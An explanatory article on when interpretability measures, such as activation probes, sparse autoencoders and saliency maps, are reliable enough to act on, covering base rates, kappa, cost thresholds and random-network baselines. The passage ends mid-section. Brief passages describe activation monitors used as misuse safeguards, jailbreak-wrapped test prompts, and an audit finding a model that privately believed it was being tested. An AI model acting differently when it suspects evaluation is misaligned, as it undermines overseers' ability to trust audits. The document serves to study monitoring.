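# When an interpretability measure is reliable enough to act on: accuracy thresholds and chance baselines

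## From a score to a decision: agreement, chance and the cost of errors

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. Anyone who runs the model can record these numbers, but a reader can't make sense of them in raw form. Researchers therefore build tools that reduce them to something usable, such as a score for how harmful a request looks or a sentence about what a part of the network responds to. An interpretability measure is a number computed from a model's internals, or a score given to an explanation of them.

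Such numbers now inform practical decisions, such as whether to block a request or escalate it for review. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that read the activations of Google's Gemini model. When the score passes a set level, the system can trigger a safeguard against misuse instead of continuing with the answer. In the same work, requests with scores in an uncertain middle range went to a larger language model for a second look, though a company could send them to a person instead.

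Measures can also inform the release of a model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, audits its models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool that translates activations into English. The tool found cases in which the model believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. Demand for such tools is growing because a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability researchers have turned towards monitoring models and investigating their misbehaviour.

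The remaining decision, which research method to pursue, is less visible. A laboratory that picks the wrong one loses months of work. Wrongly blocking a programming question annoys one customer, while a release decision based on a bad measure affects everyone who uses the model. Because the consequences differ so much, no single accuracy figure can be good enough for all these decisions.

### Probes, features and sparse autoencoders

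A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as harmful intent. To build one, researchers collect examples with known labels, run them through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages the totals over the text. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little to the running cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that having a second language model of similar ability read every conversation could double that cost.

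A feature is one direction or unit in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. A direction is a pattern of activations that rise and fall together. Networks rarely dedicate a neuron to a single concept. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", and neurons 1 and 3 "chair".

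A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that searches for such patterns without starting from a list of concepts. It learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A person or another model then names each feature, and the name can be wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might also activate on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. Attempts to use these features, for example to detect lies, generally did no better than simpler methods.

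Disappointing results like these have already changed research plans. Google DeepMind reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority, according to the title of a progress update listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks and now judged its progress by results on test tasks that stand in for real problems.

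### Error rates and the base rate

Most measures produce a score on a continuous scale, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which an action follows. Two rates then describe the errors. The detection rate (also called the true positive rate) is the share of harmful items that the measure flags, and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless items that the measure flags. People go wrong when they overlook that neither rate takes account of the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful.

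Suppose a probe detects 95% of harmful requests and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 requests would give the following counts.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are right, or about 9%. This share is the precision of the measure. With b for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives it directly:

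precision = b × D / (b × D + (1 − b) × F)

A better detection rate would hardly help, because precision would still be only 9.1% if the probe caught every harmful request. For half the alarms to be correct, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate about tenfold, to just under 0.1%. Plain accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, does not reveal this problem. The probe classifies 99.0% of requests correctly, but a probe that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.9%.

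The same arithmetic applies to computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and has about two attempted break-ins, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2%. Lowering the detection rate matters far less. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, going from 100% detection to 70% reduces precision only from 66% to 58%.

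Axelsson worried about how false alarms affect the person who answers them. He drew on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most people have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false. Nobody had run such experiments in computer security, but the concern applies to any measure whose alarms are reviewed by a person.

When harm is rare, the absence of a flag predicts that a request is harmless much more reliably than a flag predicts that it is harmful. In the table, 5 of the 98,906 unflagged requests are harmful, about 1 in 20,000. The rate was already only 1 in 1,000 before any screening, so that figure is less reassuring than it looks.

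Researchers who want to compare measures without fixing a threshold usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to how a method will perform in use. If harmful and harmless scores each follow a bell curve of the same width, a probe with 95% detection at 1% false alarms has an AUROC above 0.99, yet more than nine in ten of its alarms are false in the example. The AUROC also averages over all possible thresholds, including many with false alarm rates that no operator would tolerate.

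### Why high agreement can mean very little

Calculating an error rate requires a right answer to check against, which explanations often lack. Molnar, in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, notes that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and that researchers can only generate something resembling it with simulated data. Researchers commonly compare judges instead. Two people, or a person and a language model, label the same items, and the researchers report the agreement rate, which is the share of items that both label the same way.

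Suppose that two judges each label 5% of items positive, choosing those items at random. They both label 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the items positive and 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% negative, so they agree on 90.5% by chance. Chance agreement rises as the property becomes rarer. Random judges agree half the time when the property is present in half the items, as the plot in *Why kappa?* (2022) illustrates, but 99.8% of the time when it is present in 1 item in 1,000.

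Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, it is

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is its maximum possible value. Kappa is 0 when the judges agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If the two judges above reach 92% agreement, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

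A nearly identical agreement rate can mean something quite different elsewhere. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes a survey that asked 94 schoolchildren whether they had ever smoked, once on paper and once in an interview. The two answers matched for 91.5% of the children. Smoking was common in this group, so chance alone would have produced only 57.2% agreement, and kappa is 0.80. Bland also gives a hypothetical example in which one observer always answers "no" and another answers "no" in 80 of 100 cases. They agree on 80% of the cases, but kappa is zero.

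Sample size also matters. In the 5% example, 92% agreement on 1,000 items gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about −0.02 to 0.33, using Bland's formula for the standard error. Because the interval includes zero, 1,000 labelled items would not be enough to rule out that the judges were guessing.

Kappa values usually come with a verbal label, which is easy to trust too much. The best-known labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced the labels to keep their wording consistent while discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Other scales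 use different cutoffs, so a kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" for Landis and Koch, "good" on the scale by Altman that Bland prefers, and only "moderate" on a stricter scale by McHugh. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, an article on laboratory screening, recommends McHugh's scale where errors have serious consequences.

Choosing the right scale would not solve the problem, because kappa itself moves with the base rate. Bland gives a formula for two observers who are each correct with probability q, whatever the true answer, when a share p of the items is positive:

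kappa = p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p)]

Two observers who are each right 95% of the time have a kappa of 0.81, "almost perfect", if half the items are positive. If 5% are positive, their kappa is 0.45, and if 1% are positive, it is 0.14, "slight". The observers are equally skilled in all three cases, and their raw agreement is always 90.5%, the same as for the two judges who labelled 5% of items at random. Kappa can distinguish the skilled observers from the random judges when raw agreement cannot, but its verbal label mostly reflects how common the property was in the sample. A researcher who fills a test set with rare cases will report a higher kappa than the same judges would get on ordinary data.

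Kappa also counts a disagreement the same way whichever judge said yes, and it doesn't show whether two judges who agree are making the same mistake. Bland says that how large kappa should be depends on how the assessment will be used, so choosing a threshold requires considering the consequences of errors.

### The cost rule

Whether a precision of 9% is too low depends on what action follows an alarm and how much harm a miss would cause.

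Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard way to reason about this: estimate the probability of each possible truth, and take the action with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a given item is harmful, C_false the cost of acting on a harmless item and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Not acting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

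(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

and solving for p gives the rule: act when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The cut-off depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1%, so an operator should act even on items that are 99% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment although the payment is probably legitimate. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the operator should wait until harm is about 91% likely.

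The costs can also differ from one item to the next. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was not. By the same calculation, the bank should refuse a $10 payment when fraud is more than about 40% likely, and a $1,000 payment when it is more than about 4% likely. The costs of misusing a language model also vary, so a request for help with a petty scam and a request for help with a weapon should have different cut-offs, even if one probe scores both.

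A third option is to send the item to a reviewer. If a reviewer can settle any case correctly at a cost of C_review, review costs less than letting the item through when p exceeds C_review / C_miss, and less than blocking it when p is below 1 − C_review / C_false. If a review costs 1, a wrongful block 20 and a miss 1,000, items with p between 0.1% and 95% should go to review. The range is narrower in practice because reviewers make mistakes and have limited hours. Still, a measure too weak to justify blocking anyone can be good enough to decide which items to review.

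The rule concerns single items. To judge a measure as a whole, its operator needs the expected cost per item over all traffic, and here the base rate returns:

expected cost = b × (1 − D) × C_miss + (1 − b) × F × C_false

The first term is the cost of misses and the second is the cost of false alarms. Lowering the threshold reduces the first and increases the second, and the best threshold minimises their sum. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold for Gemini by minimising a weighted sum of errors of this general kind.

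Without a measure, one can either never act, at an average cost of b × C_miss per item, or always act, at an average cost of (1 − b) × C_false. A measure is useful for the decision only if its average cost is lower than both, whatever its AUROC. The probe in the worked example meets this condition when a miss costs between about 10.5 and 19,800 times as much as a false alarm. Never acting is better below that range, and always acting is better above it. Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* proposes the same baseline for tests of explanations, which is the best decision someone could make from the base rate alone.

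### When a score is not a probability

The cost rule needs true probabilities, so nine in ten of the items that score 0.9 must be harmful. Many classifiers output numbers between 0 and 1 that don't meet this requirement. Elkan describes one common type, the naive Bayes classifier, which usually ranks items in the right order but tends to give estimates far too close to 0 or 1. The AUROC would not reveal this fault because it depends only on the ranking.

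Training data add a second distortion. Developers often train a probe on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because harmful ones are too rare in ordinary traffic to learn from. Even if the scores are true probabilities for that balanced mixture, they are too high for real traffic. Elkan proves a correction, which is simplest to state in odds, p / (1 − p). The corrected odds are the odds from the score, multiplied by the odds of harm in real traffic and divided by the odds of harm in the training data. A score of 0.95 from balanced training means odds of 19 to 1. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, the corrected odds are about 0.019 to 1, a probability of just under 2%.

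The correction holds only if the mixture of harmful and harmless items is all that has changed, and the items of each kind still look like their training examples. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a measure was tested on and the data it is used on, often breaks that condition, for example when attackers change their wording or users paste in much longer documents. The operator can then stop treating the score as a probability and choose the threshold by experiment, as Elkan recommends for classifiers that rank items well but estimate probabilities badly. This requires threshold-setting data, which are examples kept apart from training and testing and used only to choose the threshold. These examples must resemble real use, and someone still has to estimate the real base rate.

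### What to compare a measure with

A chance baseline is the score reached by a procedure that lacks the information the measure is supposed to carry. Researchers can remove that information in several ways, so the baseline's value depends on which question they want to answer.

- Majority guess: give every item the most common label. Does the measure carry any information beyond the base rate?
- Shuffled labels: train the same probe on the same activations after assigning the labels at random. How much of the score comes from the probe's capacity to fit whatever labels it gets?
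- Random network: apply the method to a network of the same design with random weights. Does the result depend on anything that the model learned in training?
- Shuffled explanation: pair each feature or item with an explanation written for a different one. Does the content of this particular explanation matter, or would any plausible text score as well?
- Noise floor: run the measure on cases where the property should be absent, and count how often it fires. How many detections would appear if there were nothing to detect?
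- Best simple method without access to internals: try a keyword search, or ask a language model to read the text and judge it. Do the activations add anything to what an outsider could find out?

A measure can pass some of these comparisons and fail others. For example, a probe for requests to attack computers might be trained on data in which nearly every harmful example contains the word "exploit" and few harmless ones do. The probe would easily beat the majority guess and the shuffled labels. It may do nearly as well on a random network, because a word can still be identifiable after passing through random weights. A simple keyword search would match it. The probe can still be useful for blocking requests as long as attackers keep using the word, but these results give no grounds for saying that it detects the model's own representation of malice.

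The comparison that matters most depends on the decision. An engineer who wants to block attacks needs to compare the measure with the best simple method, since a company could run that instead. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with language models that read the same prompts without access to Gemini's activations. A scientist who makes a claim about what a network has learned needs a comparison with the random network, and an auditor who reports that a model suspected it was being tested needs a comparison with the noise floor.

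*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with simple techniques, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or using linear probes, and trying complicated ones only after these have failed. An SAE may therefore have to outperform both linear probes, which are a simpler way of reading the same activations, and methods that don't use the model's internals at all.

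## Random networks and random labels as a baseline

A saliency map, or heat map, colours each pixel of an image by how much it matters to a classifier's decision. In 2018 researchers had many methods of drawing these maps, and often chose between them by how the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether the maps would change if the network had learned nothing.

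Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down until no learned weights remained. They redrew the maps as they went. In the second test, they trained one network on correctly labelled images and another of the same design on images with shuffled labels, then compared the maps. A large network can memorise shuffled labels, and the second one matched them on more than 95% of its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that looks the same for this network and a normal one can't be showing how images relate to their labels. In their example of CT scans, an explanation that stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random doesn't explain the link between scan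 and diagnosis.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly reacted to random weights, and their maps looked the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative contributions, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the resulting map by a coarser one. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, passed both tests, and so did GradCAM on its own. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge because the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were random, but the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled almost immediately. Its correlation with the original map stayed high when signs were ignored but fell to zero when they were included.

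The maps looked similar after randomization because much of what they displayed came from the image. An edge detector, an image-processing routine that involves no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to those of Guided Backpropagation. Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are noise. Adebayo and colleagues also analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides one small filter across the image. In that network, the gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at edges, whatever the weights are.

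The outcome of a randomisation test also depends on the test images. In a photograph of one object on a plain background, a correct map and an edge map would highlight much the same pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for a random network. A method's failure on one randomisation test may therefore be due to the choice of images rather than a flaw in the method.

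### Random labels for probes

Probes have a similar problem. In 2019, researchers could train a probe on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech with about 97% accuracy. The activations may have encoded grammar, or the probe may have used them only to recognise the word and memorised which words are usually nouns.

To separate these, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words, because the tags follow no grammar. Shuffling the labels of individual examples would not have worked as well, since a probe's accuracy on new text would then fall to chance however good its memory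 was. With one fixed tag per word, memorisation carries over to new sentences and can be measured there. Their measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Accuracy alone slightly favors the multilayer probe, even though it learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the multilayer probe did better with random rules (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its part-of-speech selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to limit a probe's complexity, made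 no consistent difference.

Hewitt and Liang then combined random labels with a random network. They ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network and probed the result for parts of speech.

| Source of the activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Multilayer probe: accuracy | Multilayer probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
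| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Accuracy barely distinguishes ELMo's second layer from a network that has learned nothing from context, but the second layer's selectivity is about 11 points higher with the linear probe. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that still tags them correctly must be using something other than word identity. A trained network can therefore match a random one's accuracy for a different reason, and a researcher who compared only accuracy would miss the effect of training.

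Selectivity attributes all success on the control task to the probe, but some of it can come from the activations, which contain the word's identity in a form that is easier to read at some layers than at others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem when control tasks ranked its new probing method as the least selective of three, the reverse of what its other tests had found. Control tasks are still a standard baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, recommends them and treats low selectivity as a reason to be unsure what the probe used, which is safer than concluding that the property is absent.

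### Sparse autoencoders on networks that never learned anything

The case that matters most for current practice concerns SAEs. Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs the activations and by an automated explanation score, for which one language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether these numbers depend on the network having learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and prepared five versions of each:

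- Trained: the normal model.
- Step 0: the model's original weights, saved before any training.
- Re-randomised, with embeddings: every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- Re-randomised, without embeddings: the same, except that the model keeps the learned tables that convert tokens (words or fragments of words) into numbers and back.
- Control: the trained model, but each token receives a fresh random vector every time it occurs, so the same word never looks the same twice.

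The control provides the chance baseline because it breaks any stable link between the text and the activations. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions and 32 features active at a time. They drew 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by AUROC.

In the largest model, the curves for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction results were broadly similar, with the random networks closer to the trained one than to the control. The gap in explanation scores was wider in small models. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, and earlier work on single-layer networks had found that explanation scores did separate trained networks from random ones. The test thus gets harder to pass as models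 get larger, which is a problem for anyone studying the models that companies sell. The experiment could still have missed a small difference, because 100 features is a modest sample and the researchers repeated the runs with different random seeds only for the smallest model.

They ruled out some more mundane explanations. Training on ten times as much text or varying the size of the SAE within the usual range changed little. One of these checks casts almost as much doubt on the explanation score as the main result does. On the 1-billion-parameter model, they trained tiny SAEs with only twice as many features as dimensions and 4 features active at a time. Reconstruction became clearly worse, but the explanation scores stayed about the same.

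The method of randomisation also mattered. The re-randomised networks resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 network did, probably because their random weights had the same scale as the trained ones. Different kinds of random network therefore give different baselines, and a measure might beat an easy baseline but only match a harder one.

The features differed more than their scores did. One from a step-0 network responds to the word "trainers", and its strongest examples include tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. Another, from a fully re-randomised network, responds to "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. Its generated explanation wrongly describes the feature as being about people or entities with authority over something.

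Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples, then

H = − Σ p_t log p_t

The entropy H is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained network, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers hold more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise like this. Features with good explanations in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. Only the trained network also had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations, a difference that the average score did not show.

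### Why a random network has something to explain

A random network still receives real text. Heap and colleagues suggest that this text may already contain the structure SAEs are designed to find, and that random weights either preserve it or add to it.

The structure is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and can do so because only a few are present at once. Write z for a long list of concept strengths that are mostly zero or small, and D for a matrix that squeezes them into fewer dimensions. The input is then x = Dz plus a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

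Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

which has the same form, with WD in place of D. The same few concepts are still present, in new directions, and an SAE can look for them there. This holds for any W, including a random one.

Real networks also contain non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on the outputs. These outputs were fairly easy to describe with few active features, even when the inputs were plain Gaussian noise, and the same was true with word vectors. This suggests that random networks can create sparse structure as well as preserve it. The researchers leave open which effect dominates in a full-sized language model.

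Random networks may do unusually well on language, because a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept. Heap and colleagues contrast language with chess, where a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Earlier work on chess transcripts found that SAEs were considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

If a random network preserves information about its input, an SAE feature found there can be meaningful. A feature that responds to "small" does detect that word, and a description saying so is accurate. Heap and colleagues accept this and say that an SAE may be faithfully capturing the simple computation that a random network performs. But an accurate description of a feature doesn't show that the network learned the concept or uses it to produce its output. A safety auditor usually needs to establish one of those stronger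 claims.

### What supervised tests add

In *SAEBench*, a collection of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on one layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with the step-0 network as the baseline. SAEs from the trained network had only slightly higher explanation scores. Heap and colleagues found overlapping scores, but they used a slightly different scoring task, which may explain some of the disagreement.

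The trained network scored clearly higher on most of the supervised tests, which use concepts people labelled in advance. One, sparse probing, picks the single feature that best separates, say, dentists' biographies from others, and classifies the texts with that feature alone. Another starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The researchers switch off the SAE features most associated with gender, then check whether the classifier recognises the profession in biographies of men and women in both jobs.

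The gap between the trained and random networks' scores on supervised tests doesn't establish that the tests can tell a good SAE from a meaningless one, because an unknown part of it comes from the networks rather than the SAEs. Ordinary probes, which read all the activations without any SAE, were 94% accurate on the trained network and 84% on the random one. The random network's activations contain less usable information about these concepts, so even an ideal SAE would probably score lower there. Karvonen and colleagues warn that they designed their tests to compare SAEs trained on the same network. The random network even scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether switching off the features for one concept leaves others intact. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the lower starting accuracy of its probes, but a lower start also leaves less accuracy to lose,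 so the explanation isn't fully satisfying.

Comparing SAEs with individual activations from the same network avoids part of the problem. On the random network, the SAEs did about as well as individual activations read directly, or worse. On Gemma 2 2B, a trained model from Google, all the SAEs clearly beat individual activations. This contrast is better evidence that SAEs extract something from a trained network than the raw difference between trained and random scores is.

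Guessing would be right about half the time on these tasks, so the random network's 84% accuracy accounts for 34 of the 44 points by which the trained network beats guessing. Profession, topic and language obviously affect which words a text uses, and a probe can still pick up those differences when the network's weights are random. An accuracy of 84% would look respectable in a paper that reported only the majority guess as a baseline, but it would not be evidence that the network had learned anything.

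### Random parts in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and instead froze parts of the SAE at random values. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which stores each feature's direction. If the usual scores reflect what the SAE has learned, those scores should drop sharply when parts of it are frozen this way.

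The restricted SAEs scored close to normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which changes one fact in the model (such as the country Paris is in) while trying to leave others alone. However, much of this similarity comes from the mildest restriction, which leaves considerable room for learning because each direction can move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. With completely frozen directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variance that the SAE could reconstruct fell from 0.85 to 0.58. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on explanations. But on sparse probing, completely random directions matched the trained SAE at 0.70 in one setting, because with 73,728 features to pick from, some will line up with almost any concept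 by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly whether SAEs recovered them. In the more realistic version, SAEs of four designs explained 71% of the variance. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. They present these results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs and explicitly not as a verdict on SAEs themselves, which seems right given how uneven the frozen results are.

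Explanation scores can be more reliable when the rule for passing includes a baseline. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scored explanations of single weights in ordinary dense models and in sparse models, which are trained to have few non-zero weights. A weight counted as interpretable only if its score was high and confidently above a baseline for uninterpretable weights. The researchers redrew the test text to see how much of the variation in scores between weights was stable. About 85% to 90% was stable in the sparse models, compared with barely half in a pretrained dense model. Once the researchers removed high scores that were due to chance, the dense models' apparent interpretability fell sharply.

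### What a pass or a fail permits

If a measure scores the same on a random network as on a trained one, that score is not evidence that it has found something learned. The score is also a poor basis for choosing a tool to debug or audit what a model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues draw this conclusion for heat maps, and it applies equally to an average explanation score. Individual explanations may still be true, and the SAE may still have found something of interest, since the entropy results showed real differences despite equal averages. The features can also still be used to sort text.

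Passing a random-network or random-label test shows only that a measure's output depends on the trained weights, which is less than people tend to assume. A method that coloured pixels according to scrambled digits of the weights would pass, because its maps would change completely when the weights did, but the maps would be worthless. A measure that passes can also be worse than a simpler one that does the same job, and neither test would reveal this.

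### The baseline that changed DeepMind's plans

Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority in 2025 because of a comparison with a simpler measure. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on its interpretability team wanted a practical task on which SAEs should have an advantage, and chose detecting harmful requests. They expected accidental patterns in the training data to mislead a probe that used only a few meaningful SAE features less than a linear probe that used all the activations. If so, the SAE probe should cope better with unfamiliar attacks.

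To make the task difficult, the team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. They also included harmless requests that contained alarming text but asked only for its word count. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, then tested them under distribution shift on a separate set of 3,850 that included jailbreaks and disguises held out of training.

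The linear probes were nearly perfect on both familiar data and new attacks. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, the SAE probes did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on new attacks, which was the opposite of the prediction. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new attacks, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information. A 20-feature probe would easily have beaten a majority guess, so with only that baseline the team might have reported a success.

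Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found the same thing when they looked for settings in which SAE probes might help, including scarce data and mislabelled examples. Simple methods could match the probes' apparent successes. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they found a strong baseline.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the inference, arguing that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. Another commenter in the same thread added that an SAE might find the model's own concept, which could differ slightly from the one in the benchmark's labels. A linear probe trained on those labels would then score higher,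 even though the SAE had described the model more faithfully.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the update, replied that the plan changed because of a combination of failures on other practical tasks, known defects of SAEs, and the scarcity of convincing successes. He also thought the size of the gap counted against SAEs, and would have been content if they had done only slightly worse. The objection weakens the experiment as evidence about whether SAEs find a model's true concepts, but it matters much less to someone who has to detect harmful requests, because the linear probe performed better and took less compute.

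Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for exploring data and investigating puzzling behaviour. During the project, SAE probes revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The researchers cleaned up the data before the final comparison, which may have helped the linear probes too, since they could have relied on the same formatting differences. They acknowledge that this put SAEs at a slight disadvantage in the comparison.

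## Heat maps on chest X-rays compared with radiologists

GradCAM passed the 2018 randomisation tests, so its maps depend on what a network has learned. A diagnostic model scores a chest X-ray for each of a dozen or so conditions, and doctors also need the heat map to show which parts of the image a score was based on. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* explains that physicians could then see whether the model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant spots. A radiologist might dismiss a warning because the map highlights a shoulder, or accept it because the map highlights a shadow in the lung. A hospital considering buying the model might check maps for its own patients' X-rays for signs that the model relies on something other than disease.

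GradCAM works on a late layer of the network, which has reduced the X-ray to a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. Each cell has many channels, which respond to different patterns. GradCAM calculates how much the score for a condition, such as pneumonia, would change with each channel. It then uses these numbers as weights to add up the channels at each cell, and sets negative totals to zero. Software stretches the grid over the full image. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, one cell of a 14-by-14 grid covers a square about 140 pixels across.

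### The 2022 benchmark

Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how well heat maps locate disease. They trained three designs of image network on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and tested seven ways of drawing maps on ten conditions. Two board-certified radiologists outlined each condition on the test images to provide the reference. To provide a human benchmark, three other radiologists independently outlined the same conditions and marked the single most representative point of each.

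The first of the two measures is overlap, or intersection over union:

overlap = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

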